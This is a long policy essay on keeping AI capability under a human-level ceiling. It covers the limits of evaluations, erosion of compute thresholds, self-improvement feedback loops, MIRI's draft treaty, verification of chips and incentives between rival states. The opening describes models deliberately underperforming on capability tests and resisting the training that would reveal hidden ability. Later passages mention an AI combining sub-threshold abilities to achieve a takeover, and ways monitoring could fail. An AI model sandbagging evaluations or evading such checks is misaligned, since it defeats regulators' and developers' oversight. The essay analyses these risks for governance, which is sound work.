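Examiners can sometimes spot a person who is faking low ability because they fail easy questions and pass hard ones. AI models with uneven abilities show the same pattern even when they aren't hiding anything, so a strange weakness is very weak evidence of faking.

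A better check is to train the model further on good solutions to the task. If the model already had the ability, it should show it after much less training than a new skill would need. But this requires tasks with known good solutions, which much of alignment research lacks. A model that understood what was happening might also resist the training. Models can also underperform without hidden aims. For example, a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may score badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, so testers need a version without the refusals.

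A high test score is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is only weak evidence that it lacks one. A ceiling relies on low scores to establish that a model is legal. Regulators could require developers to explain, with evidence beyond the test results, why they expect a model to be below the limit.

### Speed, memory and copies

Even if testers establish that a model's answers are exactly as good as a professional's, no single answer will show how much work the model can do in total. If it works 30 times as fast as a professional and its owner runs 10,000 copies, the copies can do the work of 300,000 professionals, provided the work divides up well.

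Existing definitions handle speed awkwardly. Hendrycks and colleagues test it on simple tasks such as reading, copying and reacting, and it counts for at most ten of 100 points, however fast the system is. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks, although they would still measure it alongside the faculties. Better chips could make a system that complies with the ceiling far more powerful without changing its answers.

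Short tests also miss improvements in memory, because an hour is not enough to show what a system would learn in a month on the job. Developers now make up for weak memory by letting models take in very long texts at once, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If a developer gave a model lasting memory and let its copies share what they learned, its work on long projects might improve a great deal while its first answer on any topic was no better than before.

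*Organizing Intelligence* distinguishes what one AI system can do from what many can do together. It calls an AI "supercompetent" if it is more competent than every human in every productive field, and "supercooperative" if the average output of each member of an all-AI firm grows without limit as the firm grows. An AI could be supercooperative even if each copy were no better than a person. To account for this, a ceiling would have to limit the total amount of AI labour as well as its quality. That would require counting the chips that run the models, in addition to setting compute thresholds, which limit how much computation may go into training a model.

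### Capping only the dangerous abilities

Many of these difficulties come from measuring how closely AI resembles people. A ceiling could instead limit only the abilities that make AI dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues define several kinds of AI by such abilities and note that some may arrive before AGI and some after it. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. "Cyberwarfare AI" can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. "Recursive AI" can do all of AI research and development without people and produce markedly better systems.

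Such a cap applies the maximum rule to a short list of abilities. The invented model would be legal if its score of 3.0 was for translation and illegal if it was for hacking. AI could improve without limit in medicine, teaching and most other uses, and nobody would have to decide which human to compare it with. Each limit would also depend on the actual danger, so governments could raise the hacking limit once better security had made attacks harder.

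The cap still depends on tests that a model might fail on purpose, and it covers only dangers that someone thought to list. A system just under the limits for hacking, persuasion and earning money might also combine these abilities to manage a takeover that none of the separate tests predicted. A cautious law would also require tests of whole plans and set each limit lower than that ability alone would warrant.

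How much a cap hinders alignment work depends on which ability is capped. A model that knows little about pathogens can still study other models, so a strict limit on that knowledge hardly hinders the work. A limit on hacking hinders it more, because finding security flaws in software draws on many of the same skills as writing and testing it, and alignment experiments involve a lot of software.

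The limit on automating AI research causes the most trouble, because a system that can do alignment research can probably do most capabilities research too. A strict cap would forbid Carlsmith's alignment MVP, which is the system the ceiling is supposed to give researchers time with. A loose cap that banned only AI that does the entire job alone would restrain very little. If AI did 90% of the work in almost no time and people did the other 10% at their usual pace, research would still go about ten times as fast.

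Governments could instead leave this ability uncapped and restrict its use, by allowing such systems only in secured facilities and for approved projects. People would then have to check what the systems were really working on, but a method for understanding a model's reasoning may also show how to improve the model.

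## Whether capability would stay at the ceiling

A ceiling has to hold for years after governments agree on it. Governments can most easily limit the computation used for training, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. But AI systems could exceed the ceiling even if nobody trained a larger model. Owners can run more copies of a permitted model or let it think for longer. Engineers can build better software around it, and researchers can find methods that get more out of the same computation. AI systems may also do a growing share of that research.

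### More copies and longer thinking

Training a frontier model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate that the chips needed to train such a model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expect the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

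The first human-level systems might be much less productive than those numbers suggest. If a system needs thousands of seconds of processing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. That workforce would still grow quickly. Eth and Davidson think improvements in software double the efficiency of running AI about every six months, or fourfold a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. If both trends continued and AI labour kept its share of that capacity, the workforce would grow about thirteenfold a year without any copy becoming more capable. A workforce equivalent to 3,000 experts would become equivalent to more than 500,000 in two years.

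A larger AI workforce does not automatically have abilities that its members lack, and copies of one model probably share its blind spots. However, owners can also use the extra chips to let models think longer, and recent models do significantly better with more computation per question. A model that tests below the ceiling with little computation might exceed it with more.

### New tools for an old model

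Engineers can improve a finished model with better prompts, fine-tuning (short additional training) and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools or divides a task among several copies. According to figures collected in Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026), one such innovation usually improves a model as much as training it with 5 to 30 times more computation would. Eth and Davidson mention occasional gains of about a hundredfold in particular domains.

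These methods need little computation, so a limit on training would miss most of them. GPT-6 Astra's results in different harnesses showed how much such software can matter. But the gains are uneven, since software that helps a model operate a web browser may do nothing for its mathematics. Multiplying the gains from several methods would exaggerate their combined effect if the methods fix the same weakness. Adding tools to a frozen model probably has diminishing returns, because tools mostly bring out abilities the model already gained in training. However, nobody knows how much unused ability today's models have.

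### How fast a compute limit erodes

Better algorithms and better data reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. Suppose a ban covers every training run above 10^24 FLOP, and a model that exceeds the capability ceiling would take 10^26 FLOP to train with current methods. The ban blocks that model until the computation needed to train it has fallen a hundredfold. If that amount falls by a factor of g each year, this takes ln(100)/ln(g) years.

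The most widely used estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A later analysis with updated data gave a 95% interval for the yearly fall of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

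In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the results of 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability and compared models' scores with the computation used to train them. Their main estimate was that the training computation needed to reach a given ability fell sixfold a year, with results for different families of models ranging from 2 to 50 times.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures progress more directly, by tracking the least computation that any model had needed to reach each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks. It uses models released from 2023 to 2025. The computation needed fell about 60-fold a year by a weighted average of the results, and 16-fold by the median. The paper's overall judgement is a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

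| Estimate | Yearly fall | Years to fall a hundredfold | Years across the stated interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 times | 4.2 | 1.1 to 11 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 times | 2.6 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
| MIRI, overall judgement | 20 times | 1.5 | 0.9 to 6.6 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 1.1 | none given |

If the true rate is threefold, one thirtyfold improvement in tools would use up about three of the 4.2 years.

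The 60-fold figure is the least secure. The slopes behind it range from about 2 times to about 30,000 times a year. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band about a week later with much less estimated computation. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* concedes that nobody improved algorithms tenfold in that week. One commenter objected that developers tune newer models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training computation partly because they use more on each answer. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried much the same method, got a median of 10 times a year with a range from 2 to 400, and considered it too unreliable for their main result. MIRI replied that a crucial step in the group's preferred method relies on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. Ho, who worked on both of the lower estimates,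 now guesses about 10 times a year, which would eliminate a hundredfold margin in two years.

MIRI's figure also describes "catch-up", the fall in the computation needed to reproduce an ability that some model already has. Part of that fall comes from distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training computation. While everyone respects the ceiling, nobody has a stronger model to distil, so catch-up rates probably overstate how quickly a developer could exceed it. They are a better guide to how soon small groups could afford to train models at the ceiling outside supervised sites and use them for forbidden research.

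All these rates come from a period when companies were spending heavily on research and training ever larger models. Halting research would lower them, and limiting compute might too, even if research continued. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed known improvements from a small model and measured the effect. Those improvements explained less than a tenfold gain, and improvements they found in a survey of other work explained less than a further tenfold.

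Much of the remaining gain appeared to come from methods that become more useful as training runs grow. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over an older design at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the scale of 2023 and attributed 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. If they are right, a fixed limit on training would remove much of what has looked like algorithmic progress. Epoch AI calculates an implied rate of about 2.2 times a year at 10^23 FLOP, which would extend the time needed to erode a hundredfold margin to almost six years.

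This is encouraging for a ceiling, but it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude from experiments that used no more than 10^18 FLOP. Better data may also explain much of the progress, and Epoch AI notes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training computation. Researchers who could no longer scale up would also have more reason to look for methods that work well below the limit. Past progress is weak evidence of how many such methods exist, because few people have needed them until now.

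### When AI does the research

If AI systems take over AI research, each improvement makes them more capable or cheaper to run, so they can find the next one sooner. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Eth and Davidson describe the balance between these two effects with a number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in effectiveness when the total research effort spent on it doubles. With a fixed stock of chips and fully automated research, growth speeds up if r is above one and fades if r is below one.

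In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If the next two doublings take six and eighteen papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If the second series continued without limit, it would produce infinitely many doublings in eight months. Physical limits rule that out, but AI could improve a great deal before reaching them. In general, each doubling lasts 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

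Past research gives estimates of r for several fields, including 1.4 for computer vision, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. After allowing for gains that these measures miss, Eth and Davidson guess that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. But past researchers had more computing power every year. With the chips held constant, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both outcomes.

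A feedback loop that fades could also push capability past the ceiling. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, AI software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing down. Eth and Davidson compare this to the progress AI now makes in a year from all sources combined, including new chips. They warn that anyone planning a pause around the time AI research is automated should allow for it. On these numbers, a ban on larger training runs would still allow roughly one more year of progress at the current pace, starting from systems that can already replace AI researchers.

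The main reason to expect less progress is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and validate, and that researchers could not just scale them up from smaller versions. Millions of AI systems doing research on a fixed set of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Training a new model can also take months. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computation that experiments need, and that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Developers could also use part of each gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain in efficiency, for instance, would let them train a model with ten times more effective computation in a third of the time. Ho thinks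 that computing power will probably prevent a runaway loop, though he puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year at around 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues have since tried to measure whether the loop is already self-sustaining. They multiply the return to research effort, the increase in that effort when AI becomes more capable, and the increase in capability when algorithms improve. If the product is above one, progress accelerates without more chips or people. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate the return to research effort at 1 and the effect of better algorithms on capability at 6.5. The product therefore exceeds one if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

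Cunningham and colleagues gauge how close AI is to that threshold using a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Studies had found no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required about a ninefold gain. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further from the threshold. They also stress that the calculation is rough and that the average hides a rising trend.

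Other company figures support the same conclusion but are hard to interpret. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, report that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Some of that code may be wordy or unimportant, so the increase may overstate progress. They also report that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions in AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. AI beats people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but company tests still show low success rates on complex debugging.

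A narrower kind of acceleration may come first. AI is best suited to easily measured tasks such as speeding up training software, but these gains can run out. If the software already uses half of a chip's computing capacity, no improvement can do more than double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" that stall when progress depends on steps AI cannot yet improve. During a spurt, a model's ability to do AI research might rise sharply while its average ability barely changed, so the model could stay under a ceiling based on the average.

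*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models this feedback and finds that the point at which it becomes self-amplifying need not be tied to human level or any other level of capability. The feedback can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, so governments that wait for visible acceleration before restricting AI-led research may start too late. Even feedback that never becomes self-amplifying can carry AI over a ceiling, though more slowly.

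### Chips that pile up during the stop

A ceiling can also create an overhang, which is potential in chips or methods that developers are not allowed to use. This could cause a sudden jump in capability when the ceiling is lifted or someone breaks it. Suppose the largest computing clusters grow 2.5-fold a year while the limit on training stays the same. After five years, they would be about 98 times as large (2.5^5), and a developer could make a jump in training computation that would otherwise have taken five years. If methods also improved threefold a year, the combined jump would be equivalent to using about 24,000 times as much computation.

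This would make violations faster as well as larger. If the work divided perfectly, a training run that takes a hundred days today would take about one day on a cluster 98 times the size, so inspectors would have hours to notice a forbidden run instead of the months they have now.

Limits on chip production would reduce the problem at its source, and they are feasible because few companies can make advanced AI chips. The ceiling itself might reduce demand for chips, since nobody could sell a larger model. But companies would still want chips to run human-level systems, which could earn a lot of money, so demand might keep growing without a cap. Local opposition already restrains some data centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

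Governments could also release the overhang gradually. If they doubled the training limit every six months, developers would need a little over three years to use the full 98-fold increase, and evaluators could test the models at each step. This works only if the agreement survives until the last step, even though everyone would know how much a violator could gain by skipping ahead.

The size of the jump in ability is disputed. Under the relationship Cunningham and colleagues use, 98 times more computation adds about 30 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The relationship might not hold, because developers may lack enough good data or have trouble running a system so much larger than any they have used. The jump could also be larger than predicted if methods that work best at large scale accumulated during the stop. The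 factor of 98 assumes that computation grows 2.5 times a year for five years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that computation for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, which would give a factor of more than 3,000 over five years. A ceiling that cut investment could instead bring growth well below 2.5 times a year. Overhang is a good argument for controlling chips during a stop but a weaker one against stopping, because without a stop developers would use the same chips as soon as they had them.

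### Controls beyond a limit on training

To hold capability steady, governments would have to lower the training limit as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a limit that starts at 10^24 FLOP has to fall by two thirds annually. After 4.2 years it would reach 10^22 FLOP, the size below which the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues leaves training unmonitored, or after 2.6 years if efficiency grows sixfold annually. Inspectors would then have to look for training runs small enough to be hidden among ordinary computing, so a falling limit can hold capability steady for a few years but probably not for decades.

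A longer stop needs restrictions on research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues include them because they expect models trained at a fixed limit to become more capable, perhaps much more so. Restricting research slows the erosion of every other limit. It is also the most burdensome restriction for a human-level ceiling, because the systems meant for alignment work could also do the forbidden research. To keep these systems on approved projects, governments would have to supervise the chips that run models as well as those that train them.

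The number of chips needs a separate cap to limit the AI workforce and keep the overhang small. Evaluators would have to retest a model after changes to its tools, and also once its owners could afford to let it think much longer. Eth and Davidson also want companies to measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders. Without those figures, governments could not tell whether to lower the training limit by a factor of two or twenty each year.

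## Enforcing a ceiling by international agreement

Limits on training, chips and research hold a ceiling in place only if every country able to build frontier models obeys them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

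In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher urged governments to prepare to stop AI before agreeing on when to stop it. Their proposed Off Switch consists of the legal powers, institutions and monitoring equipment needed to halt dangerous AI activity worldwide, for decades if necessary. It could have several settings, so people who disagree about where AI should stop could still support building it. Barnett and Scher imagine an emergency response, then a pause of months or years, then a long moratorium. The pause might begin in the United States alone, to allow time for negotiation. In May 2025 they admitted that plans for an Off Switch still lacked a concrete goal. Six months later, they and two colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty of fifteen articles.

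### The draft treaty step by step

The draft is the best place to start, even though it would stop AI below human level, because a ceiling at human level would need almost everything in the draft and more.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and keep the rules up to date. Its director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

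The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation in advance, and may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. The technical body may exempt some uses, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

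A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty could not recall the published models, but it could forbid anyone to train them much further. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation went into it, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

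The next step is to find the chips. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. To find undeclared clusters, authorities would compare sales records with owners' reports, interview data centre technicians and study satellite images. They might also visit aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to hide a large data centre.

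New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and members could not sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

Inspectors inside the facilities would check that nobody was using the chips for a forbidden training run. They could use cameras and power measurements, or rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips, since training a large model needs much faster connections than running one. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

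Finally, the draft forbids research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also forbids work on better AI chips and on training methods that could let developers spread a run across unmonitored sites. Scher and colleagues think the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Incentives would help too. In the 1990s, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere, and an AI treaty could do the same for researchers whose jobs it abolished.

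### What a hidden cluster could do

The limit of 16 chips makes sense only if 16 chips cannot do much forbidden training. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 16 of them running at 40% of that peak perform about 6.3 × 10^15. At that speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes five years, but a run of 10^22 FLOP takes only 18 days. Scher and colleagues get two years and one week, respectively, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit.

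The table extends the slower estimate to larger clusters, assuming the work divides perfectly among the chips. The last column shows when authorities would finish registering clusters of each size under the draft's timetable.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 |
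| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 |

A cluster at the legal limit therefore poses little threat to the ban on large runs. But without telling anyone, its owner could pass the 10^22 threshold in under three weeks and reach 10^23, the most further training the draft allows for an existing model, in six months. Unreported training on this scale would matter more under a human-level ceiling than under MIRI's draft, because a model just below the ceiling might need only a little more training to exceed it.

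Clusters of about 1,000 H100s are the main worry. A hidden one could finish a banned training run in a month, and a government might already have enough chips to build one. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the Chinese government kept 1% of the lower figure out of the count, it would have 1,000 uncounted chips.

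Their main reply to the fear of secret state projects is that even a carefully guarded project needs many people, any of whom might talk. They also believe that large secret facilities probably did not exist in 2025, although governments may build them once they see AI as strategically important. A small hidden cluster could break the 10^24 limit but not keep up with today's largest training runs, because the same 1,000 chips would need eight years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. This protection would weaken as better methods reduced the computation needed.

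### From sanctions to sabotage

If one country suspects another of cheating, it first asks for an explanation, which the other must provide within five days. It can then request a challenge inspection, an idea the draft takes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The suspected country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, and anyone may watch the site in the meantime for people or equipment leaving.

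However, the inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that convention's council vote to stop it. A treaty capping AI at human level would do better to copy that rule and put more than two countries on its council.

Penalties start with extra monitoring, the surrender of chips and sanctions. If these fail, a member may take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on data centres. The member does not need the council's permission first, but must publicly state its target and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate. A country that wants to leave the treaty must give a year's notice and hand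 over or destroy its large clusters. Scher and colleagues include this condition partly because North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

These penalties might well deter a small country. The United States or China could veto any formal finding against itself, so the only deterrent left would be the other's threat to act alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* on that threat. They expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, because its success would threaten their survival and its loss of control over the AI would endanger everyone. Expecting sabotage, no state would make such a bid. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading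 AI powers.

Sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre. To reduce the risk of war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. Unlike a treaty, this arrangement could work without much trust or negotiation.

Barnett and Scher doubt that mutual sabotage would be stable. States would need to be able to monitor and damage one another's projects, so security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let rival governments in. They rate the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under a coordinated halt. These ratings are their own judgement, and they favour the halt.

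A human-level ceiling also complicates deterrence because, from outside, a data centre running a million AI systems on alignment research looks much like one running them on weapons design or on building a stronger AI. A rival might bomb a legal project or ignore an illegal one. Inspections would reduce that risk, so the threat of sabotage is more useful as a backup to a treaty than as a replacement for one.

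### Watching what the permitted models do

In MIRI's draft, inspectors mainly check whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Under a human-level ceiling, they would also have to check that existing models were not doing capabilities research. Scher and colleagues say it is much harder to check that an existing AI isn't doing dangerous research than to check that nobody is creating a new one. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. It matters more now that AI companies use models for a growing share of their own research.

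Slowing the connections between chips would not help, since a model doing capabilities research needs no faster connection than one doing alignment research. Tracking a few thousand people would not be enough either if millions of AI systems could do their jobs. But AI systems can leave complete records of their work. Inspectors could require owners to keep these records and could search them with other models, but they would have to trust those models and would still have to decide whether a given experiment served a forbidden purpose.

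The allowance of 16 unmonitored chips would also need to shrink. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000. Someone with stolen weights could therefore run such a model without being monitored. This risk is tolerable under the draft because the models it permits are weaker. Governments that allowed human-level models would have to protect the weights against the best state hackers, and Barnett and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI companies were far from able to do this.

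*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a speculative way to widen access to a model without monitoring every chip. A supervised data centre would perform a small part of the model's computation, such as one of its layers, while ordinary chips did the rest. Nobody could run the model without the supervised part, so inspectors could monitor its use or cut it off from one place. This would work only if that part stayed secret and users could not train a replacement.

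Two other proposals address how AI systems are run more directly than MIRI's draft does. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to prevent both AGI and superintelligence. He would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and the speed of a running system at 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. A speed limit helps maintain a ceiling by restricting how much work a permitted system can do, though owners could get around it by running many separate systems unless the rule counted them together.

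*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, would forbid superintelligence for 20 years. It would also forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems at machine speed. The second ban is simpler to state than a rule about the purpose of research, and it would block the feedback loop that makes a ceiling hard to maintain. But like a strict cap on automating AI research, it could rule out much of the alignment work that a human-level ceiling is meant to allow, so a ceiling would need an exception for approved projects.

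### How ready the tools are

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors must check that declared chips do only what their owners claim and make sure that nobody has undeclared ones. The paper describes six methods, three technical and three that rely on people. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually provide separate evidence of compliance, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once.

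The first method uses security features inside the chips to record what they do. With remote attestation, a chip could send an inspector cryptographic proof of which software it was running. This would give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but the inspector has to trust that nobody built a secret flaw into the chip. Scher and colleagues add that owners of existing chips could refuse to install the necessary updates.

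The second method uses devices that intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. In the third, inspectors rerun samples of a declared training run on a computer they trust, then use power meters to check whether all the declared work accounts for the electricity the data centre used. Both methods could work with existing chips, but researchers still have to solve some basic problems, such as how to reliably spot code and data that a cheat has designed to pass a partial rerun.

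Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies need less new technology than sensors do. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. MIRI's draft agreement would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and cancel any contract that forbids them to speak. Nuclear inspection agreements have no such protection. People can also answer questions that are too vague to settle with a sensor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends whistleblowers and interviews for checking loosely defined safety commitments. A promise to use AI only for alignment research would be one such commitment.

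Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip features able to resist a cheating government would take two to five years to develop, and more than a year later they knew of no significant progress. The version of their proposal presented at a 2026 conference still begins with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. A treaty in the next year or two would therefore probably need large teams of inspectors on site.

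Even mature technology would leave small, hidden clusters of chips uncovered. Baker and colleagues study the use of thousands of chips over several months, which covers frontier training but not a cluster of a few hundred. To find these, governments would have to rely mainly on informers, spies and sales records.

### Secrets, privacy and methods that need few chips

Inspections could spread the knowledge that a ceiling is meant to contain. MIRI's draft lets inspectors read a company's training code and data on site but forbids them to remove any storage device. Members would not get access to one another's models without the owner's permission. But an expert can remember a training method after reading it once, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. Baker and colleagues want devices that reveal only whether a rule has been broken, which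 would help a great deal if they worked. Until then, companies would have to accept some leaks or governments would have to accept less certainty about compliance. Military data centres are the hardest case, because they are an obvious place to hide a project but the draft allows less physical access there, with more automated checks.

The draft also raises a privacy problem, because it would have governments track researchers' jobs and interview them about their work, powers an authoritarian government could easily abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research, and that an uncontrolled race is a greater threat to freedom because it could leave ten or fewer people in control of superintelligence. This is a fair answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doesn't would see only the new government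 powers.

A human-level ceiling would make enforcement more intrusive, because checking how people use AI means seeing some of what they ask it. Governments could limit this by inspecting large research projects rather than ordinary users. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar limit based on scale, and would require several parties to agree before anyone used chip controls to enforce a rule.

The hardest objection to answer is that dangerous AI might be built with few chips. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would fail if an approach to AI that used far less computation succeeded. Even steady improvement in current methods would eventually make consumer computers dangerous, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. A single discovery as important as the transformer could make them dangerous sooner and without warning.

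Their answer is to restrict the research early, while few people can do it and most of them would obey the law. That answer is weaker under a human-level ceiling, because a stolen or published model could replace the rare experts, as Dickens fears. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how far AI could spread before an Off Switch became unworkable. Publishing the weights of a human-level model would probably make it unworkable, so a treaty that permitted such models would have to ban their open release from the start.

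## The incentives of companies and states

Even a treaty with good inspections needs governments that want to sign it and companies that don't use their money and influence to keep them from signing. Whether a company or government wants to hold AI at roughly human level depends on what it expects to gain by going further, what it could lose if that goes wrong, and what it thinks its rivals will do.

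### When a joint stop holds

Suppose two rival companies or countries have both reached the human-level ceiling. If both stop there, each gets a benefit B from the AI it already has. If one continues alone, it gains V with probability 1 − p, and with probability p it causes a disaster and loses C. If one stops, the other does better by stopping too when B > (1 − p)V − pC, or equivalently when p > (V − B)/(V + C).

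With V = 10, B = 4 and C = 100, the threshold is 6/110, or about 5.5%. At a 10% chance of disaster, going on alone is worth −1 and stopping is worth 4. At 2%, going on alone is worth 7.8. These numbers are invented, but whenever the possible loss is much larger than the prize, a fairly small chance of disaster is enough to make stopping the better choice.

The calculation changes if the rival keeps racing. Assume that a disaster hurts both sides equally, that two racers are equally likely to win, and that the loser gets nothing. Stopping is then worth −pC and racing is worth (1 − p)V/2 − pC. The expected loss from disaster is the same either way, so racing is better at any p below 100%. A government that would gladly stop alongside its rival will therefore keep racing if it is sure the rival won't stop. If it is unsure, stopping is the better bet only when it is confident enough that the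 rival will stop too.

| Chance of disaster (p) | Value of going on alone | Confidence needed that the rival will stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 6% | 3.4 | 89% |
| 10% | −1 | 47% |
| 20% | −12 | 20% |

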